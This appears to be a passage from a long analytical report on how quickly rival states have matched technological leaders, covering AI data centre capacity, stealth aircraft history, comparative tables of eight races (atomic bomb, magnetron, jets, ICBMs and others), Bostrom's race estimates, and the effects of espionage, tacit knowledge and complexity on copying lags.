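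Horinger is a little more than two years behind the American frontier. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the fourteenfold gap between the two data centres is almost four doublings, or about 27 months. This is consistent with the size of Colossus 1, the record holder in August 2024, which had about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s early in 2028, a level the record passed around the end of 2024. Unless Huawei builds faster or another Chinese site overtakes Horinger, the lag will by then have grown to more than three years.

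## Stealth aircraft and published Soviet physics

A stealth aircraft sends back so little of a radar's signal that air defences detect it late or not at all. The United States flew the first one, a small demonstrator called Have Blue, in December 1977, and the first one built for combat, the F-117, in June 1981. The F-117's designers drew on a book that a Soviet physicist had published openly in 1962. Yet Russia did not fly a stealth fighter until January 2010, a replication lag of more than 28 years behind the F-117, and China followed a year later.

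### How large an aircraft looks to radar

An object's radar cross-section is the silhouette area of a metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. It can depend much more on shape than on size. For a flat metal plate facing the radar,

radar cross-section = 4π × (area)² ÷ (wavelength)²

A plate one metre square, facing a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, has a radar cross-section of about 14,000 square metres. Tilting the plate sends most of the reflection away from the radar and makes the cross-section tiny.

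Hiding an aircraft from radar takes an enormous reduction in its cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. The waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Halving the cross-section therefore shortens the detection range by only 16 percent. In 1974, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set a goal of cutting the detection range to a tenth, which meant cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth, according to the historian Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021). Soviet-made air defences had given them a strong reason to try. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Arab forces shot down 109 Israeli aircraft in 18 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

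Designers first needed a way to predict the radar cross-section of an aircraft they had not yet built. Physicists could solve the equations exactly only for a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an endless cylinder. An aircraft has hundreds of surfaces, and its echo changes with the viewing angle, the wavelength and any radar-absorbing coating. Air & Space Magazine's *Unconventional Weapon* notes that the computers of the early 1970s could not handle such a complex calculation.

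### What Ufimtsev worked out

Pyotr Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute. His book, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), improved on an older approximation called physical optics. A radar wave makes electric currents flow in a metal surface, and those currents radiate the echo. Physical optics assumes that the current at each lit point is the same as on an endless flat sheet, and that no current flows in the shadow. This works well in the middle of a large, smooth surface but fails near an edge, where extra currents flow, mostly within about a wavelength of it.

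Ufimtsev had no simple formula for these extra currents, so he found their echo indirectly. Close up, the edge of a disk or cylinder resembles the edge of an infinite wedge, for which physicists already had an exact solution. He subtracted the physical-optics answer from the exact one to get the edge's contribution. He added these contributions to the echo from the surfaces, then accounted for waves that travel from one edge to another and scatter again.

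On an ordinary aircraft, strong reflections from the body and tail mask most of the echoes from the edges. But once designers have tilted every large surface away from the radar, the edges produce much of the echo that remains. Ufimtsev's book covers only simple shapes such as strips, disks, cylinders and cones, not aircraft.

### From Moscow to Lockheed

The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and approved it for unlimited public release. Ideas had also reached the Soviet Union from the United States, since Ufimtsev kept up with unclassified American research.

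The popular story of what happened next comes from Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced projects unit, the Skunk Works. Rich recalls that Denys Overholser, one of his young engineers, brought him an idea based on a forgotten Russian paper (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117, Dies*). Overholser wrote Echo 1, a computer program that calculated the radar cross-section of an aircraft made of flat panels. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes a passage from Rich's memoir in which Overholser explains that Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate the echoes from a wing's surface and edge and combine them. Rich called the work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology", according to the National Security Archive.

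Some retellings get details wrong. Small Wars Journal says Overholser found the paper in 1972, at age 36, but he was born in 1939 and turned 36 in 1975, the year Lockheed designed its entry. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* dates the Soviet work to 1966, four years too late.

The story also gives too much credit to Overholser and the Soviet book he read. The aviation site AirVectors credits the idea of flat panels to Bill Schroeder, a Lockheed mathematician, and says that Overholser then wrote Echo 1 within five weeks. Overholser shares the patent on Lockheed's design with two colleagues, according to the National Academies' *Richard Scherrer*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* attributes the calculations to "well-established mathematical formulas", which suggests that they didn't come from a single Soviet discovery.

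Westwick found that the engineers who valued Ufimtsev's theory most were at Northrop, Lockheed's competitor, which had been building up a group of radar physicists since the early 1960s. Northrop still lost the first contest. According to *The Advent of Stealth*, by Pioneers of Stealth, an association of participants, Lockheed met DARPA's target in the spring of 1975, two months before Northrop. According to DARPA, McDonnell Douglas identified suitable targets before either of them but could not design an aircraft that met them. All three companies could have read the translation, so access to the theory does not explain why Lockheed won. Westwick argues that Lockheed won because it put radar experts in charge of the shape, while Northrop compromised with its aerodynamicists.

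Ufimtsev's theory clearly helped, but it is hard to say how much time it saved. Both companies could also measure edge echoes by putting models on a radar test range. Without the theory, they would probably have had to build and test more models.

### What the theory could not supply

Lockheed's computer program, Echo 1, could calculate in only two dimensions, so the designers used flat panels, which it could handle. Northrop relied more on physical intuition and kept some curves. The curves hurt Northrop in the first contest but later helped it win the contract for the B-2, a long-range bomber that needed better aerodynamics.

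A shape chosen to evade radar tends to fly badly. Westwick's *Hayalet Uçaklar Teknik Evrim* (2024), the Turkish edition of his book on stealth, describes Lockheed's first design as unstable in all three directions. A computer had to correct its flight faster than a pilot could react. NASA and the Air Force had been supporting research on such "fly-by-wire" controls for more than a decade, and Lockheed took components from the F-16 fighter, according to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey*. The engines, landing gear and ejection seat also came from existing aircraft. Reusing parts helped Lockheed fly Have Blue only 20 months after getting a contract.

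Factory workers then had to build the panels to unusually fine tolerances and cover them with radar-absorbing materials. Many of these materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity, and one Lockheed manager compared them to living creatures. Both companies kept designers and production staff in the same building, so workers could tell a designer directly that a part was impossible to make.

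Lockheed won the F-117 contract in November 1978 and first flew the aircraft 31 months later. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon revealed it in November 1988. It was about 20 metres long but looked about as big as a marble on radar. Iraq's air defences did not shoot down any F-117s in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Dating the Russian and Chinese aircraft

The Russian Su-57 and the Chinese J-20 are supersonic fighters, closer in function to the American F-22 than to the F-117, which was a slower ground-attack aircraft. The lag therefore depends heavily on which American aircraft they are compared with.

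| Milestone | United States | Russia | China | Lag of the first rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a stealth aircraft for combat | June 1981 (F-117) | January 2010 | January 2011 | 28 years 7 months |
| Stealth aircraft in service | October 1983 (F-117) | December 2020 | 2017 | More than 33 years |
| First flight of a supersonic stealth fighter | August 1990 (YF-23) | January 2010 | January 2011 | 19 years 5 months |
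| Supersonic stealth fighter in service | December 2005 (F-22) | December 2020 | 2017 | 11 to 12 years |

The YF-23 was a Northrop prototype that lost to the F-22. Russia flew its stealth fighter before China did, but China put one into service first and has built far more. The Russian service date is when the air force received its first production Su-57, a year after the aircraft originally meant for delivery crashed. These dates don't show whether the aircraft were equally hard to detect. All three governments keep the exact radar cross-sections secret, and many Western analysts doubt that the Su-57 matches the American fighters.

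Most of Russia's lag came from starting late. In 2002, almost 21 years after the F-117's first flight, the government chose Sukhoi to design the Su-57, which first flew less than eight years later. China's starting date is less certain. Its research seems to have begun in the 1990s, and the air force settled on the J-20's design only around 2008.

### Why the rivals started so late

American officials originally aimed for secrecy to protect stealth for only three to five years, according to *Pioneers of Stealth*. Overholser recalls in HarpGamer's *Nighthawk Memories* that Lockheed marked its Have Blue proposal "confidential", and that two weeks later it was classified so highly that only two of his engineering colleagues had the necessary Pentagon clearance.

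The Soviets had learned about the American stealth programme by 1975 from the American trade press. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, publicly confirmed that the technology worked, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft* recounts. The US kept the F-117's shape secret until 1988 and its materials secret for longer. Leaks were little help with the details. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. But a rival that wanted a stealth aircraft could have started its own research in 1980, and the Soviet Union already had Ufimtsev's published physics to build on.

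According to Rich's memoir, Ufimtsev said that senior Soviet designers had shown no interest in his theories. Soviet radar designers had likewise made little use of the cavity magnetron that their colleagues described in print in 1940. Stealth may have been neglected partly because the Soviet Union had less need for it. The United States wanted aircraft that could get past dense Soviet air defences, while Soviet plans for striking America depended mainly on missiles.

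Soviet strategists took stealth seriously once they heard about it. According to Westwick, they combined it with precision weapons in a theory of a coming military revolution, and saw the implications sooner than many Americans did. Acting on that theory would have required good computers to calculate radar echoes and control unstable aircraft, but Soviet copies of American processors were appearing up to seven years after the originals. Then the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and orders for new aircraft almost stopped. A fighter that MiG had begun in the 1980s did not fly until 2000, and Russia never put it into production.

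Cost would have been a serious obstacle even without the Soviet collapse. The United States spent about $2 billion on each of its 21 B-2s, including development. China had little chance of starting a stealth program in the early 1980s, when its factories were still building fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s.

Manufacturing slowed the work for countries that did start. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviets could not have reproduced his earlier SR-71 spy plane even from its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. He was praising his own factory, but Westwick also thinks that manufacturing problems like these have made it hard for other countries to build stealth aircraft, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli use the J-20 as evidence for a similar argument. Still, Russia took eight years from choosing a designer to first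 flight, which suggests that manufacturing explains much less of its lag than its late start does.

### Wreckage and spies

Soviet intelligence tried hard to penetrate the American companies working on stealth. In 1981 the FBI arrested William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft who had sold secret documents to a Polish agent. Three years later it caught Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer, offering stealth documents to undercover FBI agents he thought were Soviet officers. The full extent of Soviet spying is unknown, but it did not lead to a Soviet stealth aircraft.

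On 27 March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 near Belgrade, and the city's aviation museum displays some of the wreckage. In 2011 Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief during the war, said that Chinese agents had bought pieces from local farmers. Chinese officials denied it, and no public evidence connects any piece to China's J-20 stealth fighter. Fragments could have helped Chinese or Russian engineers analyse the coatings and the structure of the panels. They would have been less useful for designing the J-20's shape, since its smooth curves resemble the F-22's more than the F-117's flat panels, which Lockheed had chosen because of the limits of computers in 1975.

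There is better evidence that China obtained American secrets from Noshir Gowadia, who had worked on the B-2's propulsion at Northrop. An American jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years in January 2011, two weeks after the J-20's first flight. The court found that he had helped China design an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect. Chinese engineers might have applied some of the same principles to the J-20, but this is conjecture.

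Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping two hackers in China steal data on American military aircraft. The thefts ran from 2008 to 2014 and included files on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. The case proves that the men took the files and meant them to be useful in China, but not that the J-20's designers used them. Any files taken after January 2011 came too late for the first J-20, though they could have influenced later prototypes, which Chinese engineers were still changing in 2014.

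## The cases compared

In the eight historical cases, the first rival took between six months and almost 29 years to match the leader. The table gives each lag at a main milestone and a second one, because the lag often depends on which milestone is used. For the magnetron, Germany counts as Britain's first rival rather than the United States, because Britain gave the device to the Americans.

| Technology | Leader, then first rival | Lag at the main milestone | Lag at another milestone | Main channel | Estimated time saved |
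|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, Soviet Union | First test: 4 years 1 month | First reactor: 4 years | Espionage and own work | 1 to 2 years, at most 3 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, Soviet Union | First two-stage test: 3 years 1 month | Any thermonuclear bomb: 9 months | Own work | Unknown, possibly none |
| Cavity magnetron | Britain, Germany | 10-kilowatt tube: 2 years 7 months | 100-kilowatt tube: 3 years 10 months | Captured hardware | About 2 years for the United States, from the British gift |
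| Jet aircraft | Germany, Britain | First flight: 1 year 9 months | Fighters on operations: days | Own work | About 2 years for the Soviet Union, from buying British engines |
| ICBM | Soviet Union, United States | First full-range flight: 1 year 3 months | On alert: Soviet Union 2 months behind | Own work, building on the V-2 | Several years for the Soviet Union, from the V-2 |
| Transistor | United States, France | First working device: 6 months | Silicon transistor in production: 4 years (Britain) | Own work | No estimate |
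| Computers and chips | United States, Soviet Union | IBM System/360: about 7 years | Intel 8080: up to 5 years | Espionage and hardware | No estimate |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, Russia | First flight: 28 years 7 months | Supersonic fighter in service: 11 to 12 years (China) | Own work | No estimate |

The median lag at the main milestones is 34 months. Using the shorter lag in every row lowers the median to 20 months, and using the longer one raises it to 47. Someone could therefore use accurate dates to argue either that rivals catch up quickly or that they catch up slowly.

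Several estimates of the time rivals saved through outside help come to about two years, whether the help came from spies, a gift or a purchase. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions about two years for atomic espionage, "according to some estimates". This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two years is the sort of figure people choose when they are sure that help mattered but cannot measure its effect. American forecasters similarly kept predicting that the Soviet bomb was five years away.

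### Bostrom's table of races

Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He estimated the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union at 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for ICBMs and 60 for missiles whose warheads can hit separate targets. The median gap is 20 months. As Katja Grace summarises it, leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead.

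His figures for the fission bomb and the satellite match the dates of the first tests and launches. The fusion entry is confusing because his table gives 1953 as the Soviet date, but his 36-month gap runs to the 1955 test of a two-stage bomb. He explains in an endnote that he considers the 1955 bomb the first "true" one. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* also uses the 1955 test, putting the American lead at more than three years.

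For ICBMs, Bostrom counts deployed missiles, which makes the United States the leader. The gap between the first missiles on alert was closer to two months than four, but it depends on when a missile counts as deployed. If the measure is the first full-range flight, the Soviet Union led by 15 months.

His one-month gap in human spaceflight is the most misleading entry. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Alan Shepard's flight that May lasted 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American in orbit in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

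All six of Bostrom's races were between the same two countries and involved nuclear weapons or large rockets. He left out radar because he could not find exact dates for it. His sample therefore contains no sale, gift or licence, and no lag as long as the one for stealth. He also argues that lags have shortened over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans needed over a thousand to learn to make porcelain. But the eight cases above do not continue this trend, because the two most recent technologies had the two longest lags.

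### What each channel did

Every rival needed capable engineers of its own, so the last column of this table shows only whether the rival managed without outside help.

| Channel | What it supplied | Part of the lag it shortened | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Designs and answers to specific problems | Mostly build time | In none of the cases |
| Publication | Scientific principles and news that something worked | Mostly start delay | Once, for British laboratory transistors |
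| Hardware | A specimen to measure and copy | Both | Nearly, for the German magnetron |
| People | Explanations and tacit knowledge | Build time | In none of the cases |
| Licences and gifts | Drawings, specimens and advice together | Build time | Yes, but as a package of several channels |
| Independent work | The rival's own solution | Start delay, when it began before the leader succeeded | Yes, for the British jet and the French transistor |

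Public events shortened start delays far more reliably than secret information did. The Soviet government made the atomic bomb its first priority two weeks after Hiroshima, although it had been receiving spies' reports for years. According to Holloway's interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until Truman announced the American programme the following January. Beria then immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within four weeks. Five weeks after Sputnik, the American government let the Army prepare a satellite, and Germany set up its magnetron committee within three weeks of the crash near Rotterdam. The exception is stealth, which the United States confirmed publicly in 1980 without setting off a comparable rush.

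Hardware and people helped less than these cases suggest, because the rivals that used them well already had strong industries. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) describes two countries without that advantage. Libya bought everything that the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, and when it gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Argentina's president, Juan Perón, recruited scientists from Nazi Germany and put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of nuclear research. In 1951 Perón falsely announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion.

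### Does espionage explain the short lags?

Espionage was a main channel in only two of the eight cases, the atomic bomb and Soviet computers, although the bomb has made it the best-known explanation for a rival's quick success. Those two cases had two of the three longest lags. In the three cases with the shortest lags, the transistor, the ICBM and the jet, rivals relied mainly on their own work. Open transfer was also faster than spying. Bell Telephone Laboratories copied the magnetron within eleven weeks of seeing it, and General Electric had a version of Whittle's engine running in under six months.

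This doesn't show that spying is useless. Governments tend to steal designs when they have fallen behind, so spying and long lags would go together even if spying helped, just as people taking medicine are sicker on average than people who aren't. The fair comparison is between a rival with its spies and the same rival without them. For the atomic bomb, the lag was four years with spies and would have been five to seven without them.

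Even getting secret information early may save little time. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, the Soviets learned through intelligence about the unusual properties of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in fusion, more than three years before anyone published them. The Soviet two-stage bomb still came three years after the American one, because Soviet physicists had not yet found the right design.

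Short lags do not need much explaining when both sides start at about the same time. Suppose two equally able projects start together and share nothing, and that their completion times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the second will finish later than the first by

expected gap = 2σ ÷ √π ≈ 1.13σ

If σ is one year, luck alone separates two well-matched projects by about 13 or 14 months on average. With three projects, the expected gap between the first two is 0.85σ, and with ten it is 0.54σ. A lag of about a year, like those for the ICBM and the jet, is therefore roughly what we would expect if well-matched rivals worked independently.

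In cryptography, the second group did not know that the problem had already been solved. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main methods of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. They kept the methods secret. Academics found them independently only a few years later and published them in 1976 and 1978. The public did not learn of the British discovery until 1997.

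### What the famous cases leave out

Eight cases are too few to support a reliable average, and choosing famous ones skews the sample. People remember races in which a frightening rival caught up or the leader guarded its secret closely. In a comment that Grace includes in her post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is worth more when many people use it. The transistor fits his description, but most of the other cases do not. In a less dramatic sample, rivals would probably have obtained the technology through licences more often and through spying less often.

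A fuller list of cases would also contain more failures. Hymans counts seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's outcome was undecided. The ten successful projects took about ten years on average, but that average leaves out the seven projects that had not succeeded. The perfect early record also depends on a definition that excludes wartime Germany, which Gordin counts as a failure.

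Hymans mainly blames leaders who bullied their scientists. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team when the first machine would run. The engineer thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised it in one year. He was given 45 days, and in the rush the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Stalin's scientists also worked in fear, but Hymans thinks they kept enough professional independence to do good work.

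The best-known unfinished race was to the Moon. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing, and two astronauts landed in July 1969. The Soviet government approved its own landing programme in August 1964, 59 months before the American landing, so its start delay is minus 59 months. Its N1 rocket failed on all four test launches between 1969 and 1972, and the government halted the programme in 1974, almost five years after the American landing. No other country has landed people on the Moon, so the lag stands at more than 57 years. Adding this case to the table would raise the median only from 34 to 37 months, but would make it impossible to calculate an average. The Soviet attempt might easily have gone unrecorded, because officials denied it until 1989.

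The eight cases are also less independent than they look. The Soviet Union or Russia was the first rival in four of them, and Soviet engineers copied German rockets and jet engines in two more. According to Holloway, Stalin expected another major war in 20 or 30 years and decided to invest heavily in the bomb, rockets, radar and jets together. Germany's defeat gave these programmes uranium, missiles, engines and specialists. Few rivals will be able to search a defeated enemy's factories, and few governments could impose such hardship on their people.

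### Comparisons that hold up

Because of these limits, the median is a poor forecast for any new technology, and the cases do not support a ranking of the channels by time saved. Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, since they involve the same technology and often the same country.

The most consistent delay is between a first copy and useful production. Germany copied the magnetron in six weeks but needed 17 months to deliver about 35 redesigned radars. The Soviet version of the V-2 flew in 1948 and entered service two years later. British firms built laboratory transistors within six weeks of Bell's announcement and began factory production nearly four years later. These examples include dictatorships and democracies, war and peace, and secret and published technologies, so the pattern is hard to attribute to any of those conditions.

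German engineers working from wreckage took only about four weeks longer to deliver their first few copies of the magnetron than Bell, which had British help. Both sides had excellent radio engineers, so the small difference suggests that a captured specimen can replace most of the leader's help in making the first few copies, though not necessarily in mass production.

The comparison between Britain and the Soviet Union over the atomic bomb is also valid, within limits. Britain's experienced designers took almost two years longer to get from decision to test than Soviet engineers with a stolen design, so knowing how to build the bomb was not enough to build one quickly.

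## Features that make a technology slow to copy

Skills that take years to learn, and machines with thousands of parts that must work together, delayed rivals longer than the need for scarce materials or huge factories. Governments in a hurry usually overcame these last two obstacles. No feature predicts a lag by itself, because the lag also depends on how early the rival starts and how capable it is.

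### Materials, plants and precision

A government can often find another source of a scarce material if it has a few years and enough labour. The Soviet Union overcame its apparent shortage of uranium by mining low-grade ore. Germany in 1944 had neither the time nor the labour, and its jet engines wore out within hours partly because it lacked metals for heat-resistant steel.

Having to build large plants can slow a rival, but the plants give it little advantage until it knows what to build. Britain had experienced bomb designers, but its atomic bomb was delayed because it had no plants to make plutonium. The Soviet Union was ahead of the Americans in producing fuel for the hydrogen bomb, but it tested a two-stage bomb three years after they did because it lacked the right design.

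Some technologies also demand extreme precision in manufacturing. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that three loose screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. It also says that the Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union got around this in the early 1980s by illegally buying better machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine.

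The magnetron needed accurate machining too, but Germany copied it in six weeks. Skilled machinists can make a few precise parts by hand. Precision slows a rival more when thousands of parts need it, or when nobody will sell the rival the right tools.

### Tacit knowledge

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They interviewed American bomb designers and studied how the bomb had spread, and concluded that designers rely on judgement acquired through practice and from experienced colleagues. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they argued that the world could therefore lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. A country that wanted them again would know they were possible and could read the old papers, but would have to reinvent part of the work.

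The United States lost the skill to make a material it had invented, and had to recover it. It needed the material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads, but failed to reproduce it in the 1990s and again in 2005. Gilli and Gilli report that few records existed of how workers had made it in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

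Better records might have prevented some of that loss. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers knowledge that people have not put into words "and perhaps cannot". If somebody writes down the part that can be put into words, a rival may be able to steal it.

The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is the clearest counterexample to the idea that tacit knowledge makes nuclear weapons slow to copy. Three physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public sources, but they never had to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a country needs for a bomb, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The need for tacit knowledge is probably a greater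 obstacle to building a bomb than to working out its basic design.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have become more complex. Before the First World War, a rival could use the skills and machine tools of its ordinary industry, and any knowledge it lacked was simple enough to write down or for one engineer to bring from abroad. Gilli and Gilli think that ordinary industry is no longer enough to make advanced weapons and that the missing knowledge is too complex to transfer in these ways, so stolen files help much less than people assume.

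A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Components can interfere with one another, and *n* components form

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Complex technologies are slow to copy partly because engineers have to find out which components affect each other. An aircraft with 500 components has about 125,000 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion, though the components in most pairs don't affect each other. Complex designs also involve more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could now reveal only a small part of the design.

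The first of their two cases is HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that Britain commissioned in 1906 and that had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its navy, opposed more capable ships because of their cost. German yards had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903 but kept working on older designs until late 1905.

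Germany nevertheless matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were making good turbines without foreign partners, and six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight inches from a British competitor. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones.

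The second case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China had much more outside help than Germany. It bought Russian aircraft and engines, hired foreign engineers and attracted Western aerospace companies. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. But China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017, and Gilli and Gilli considered it inferior, with weak engines, faulty flight software and small forward wings that made it easier to detect on radar.

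They also cite an estimate that a J-20 costs $100–120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22. They think this saving of 16 to 30 percent is small for a country that spied so much. The Belfer Center (2015) had already reported that China struggled to gain a competitive advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legitimately.

### How far complexity explains the difference

China lagged more because it started late than because it worked slowly. The F-22 and the J-20, which China began in the late 1990s, each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service. Imitation saved China little time, as Gilli and Gilli say. The intercontinental missile was also very complex for its time, yet the United States matched the Soviet flight within 15 months because both countries had fully committed in the same month to building one.

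Germany and China also differed in ways that weaken the comparison. Gilli and Gilli rate both as inexperienced at making the weapon they were trying to match, but they attribute much of Germany's success to Krupp's steelmaking and a superior chemical industry. When China began the J-20, its experience of building combat aircraft was mostly limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in lag must therefore reflect the strength of each country's industry rather than the complexity of the weapon.

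In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He was responding to political scientists, who had raised most of the objections to the Gillis' argument and believed that a sufficiently determined country could build whatever it wanted. Andrea Gilli did not expect 3D printing to make copying such technology easy soon, because it can make some components but not a whole engine or radar.

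Gady also asked whether China needed to copy American weapons at all. An anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while an American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli pointed out that China was building carriers too, which suggested it did not think missiles were enough. But a missile that keeps carriers away from China's coast could deprive the United States of much of its advantage there, even if China never matches the carrier.

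China has made progress since 2019. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* describes a Beijing parade in September 2025 that included a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and transport aircraft with China's first home-grown high-bypass engine, an efficient type. According to the Lowy Institute, clearer photographs of a tailless Chinese stealth prototype appeared the same year. The engines are still the best evidence for Gilli and Gilli, because it remains unclear how many J-20s have the engine that China designed for them. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up for a fraction of the cost and time, not that it would fail.

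### Moving targets and visible success

Continual improvement is more of a problem for a rival that waits for each finished product and then copies it than for one that develops its own. Soviet computer engineers kept copying American processors that were out of date by the time the copies were ready. Before 1914, German engineers were developing their own equipment for aiming naval guns, and they bought a British rangefinder only for comparison. They had started with a much clumsier device than the Royal Navy's, which the British improved several times after 1908, but they matched the British equipment and by some measures did better.

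A visible success usually prompts rivals to start sooner, as Hiroshima did, but the public confirmation of stealth in 1980 did not. Tirpitz's navy also learned of the Dreadnought early and did little in response. Proof that a technology works spurs a rival only if the rival wants it and thinks it can afford it.

Companies rarely keep their plans secret for long. When a firm decided to develop a new product or process, its rivals typically learned of the decision within 12 to 18 months, according to a survey of 100 American firms that Mansfield published in 1985. If development takes three years, a competitor can start work well before the launch, which makes its start delay negative.

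Ideas take years to show up in other firms' work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to estimate how quickly ideas spread between American firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology for the same group of firms.

### The rival's skill, priority and management

China tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb before France did, largely because its government had made the bomb a priority much earlier. China also gave fighter engines high priority, but still took decades to master them. General technical skill is not enough either. Japan was a leader in high technology in the 1980s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades, yet Gilli and Gilli quote an assessment that its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

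Nuclear programmes are a good test of how much management matters. Projects begun after 1970 took longer than earlier ones, and most failed, even though much more information and equipment was available. This suggests that technical difficulty does not explain the results. Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that building a bomb has become technically easier but managing the project is as hard as ever.

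The main example of good management in the Carnegie Endowment's account (2013) is China, where Mao Zedong pushed hard for a nuclear bomb but let the programme's gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, run it freely. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his generals to produce a bomb after India's test in 1974, and they failed.

There are other explanations for the later delays. An ISSF roundtable that found Hymans convincing also mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, the year that separates his two groups. For Iran, Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* lists inspections, sanctions, sabotaged imports and the killing of scientists. By 1970, most of the strongest industrial countries had already built a bomb or had an ally with one, so the later group was weaker from the start. Hymans's 17 projects are too few to separate these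 causes, although management clearly contributed to some of the failures.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has proposed two more limits. He argues that fewer countries adopt a military innovation if it is very expensive or requires their armed forces to change how they recruit, train and fight. A country that cannot afford it may look for an ally instead. Horowitz focuses mainly on whether armed forces can use an innovation, and he thinks copying a particular piece of hardware is not especially difficult. Gilli and Gilli disagree with him about the hardware.

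Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis that found China sees advanced technology as the basis of American success with stealth. The analysis attributes that success to combining stealth with the rest of an air campaign. This is one air force's opinion of its rival, but if it is right, China could match the aircraft years before it matches the way the United States uses them.

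How easily an organisation can change is hard to measure. In his study of suicide bombing, Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a proxy. Gilli and Gilli argued in H-Diplo/ISSF that the groups' size would be a better one.

### Faster copying in civilian industry

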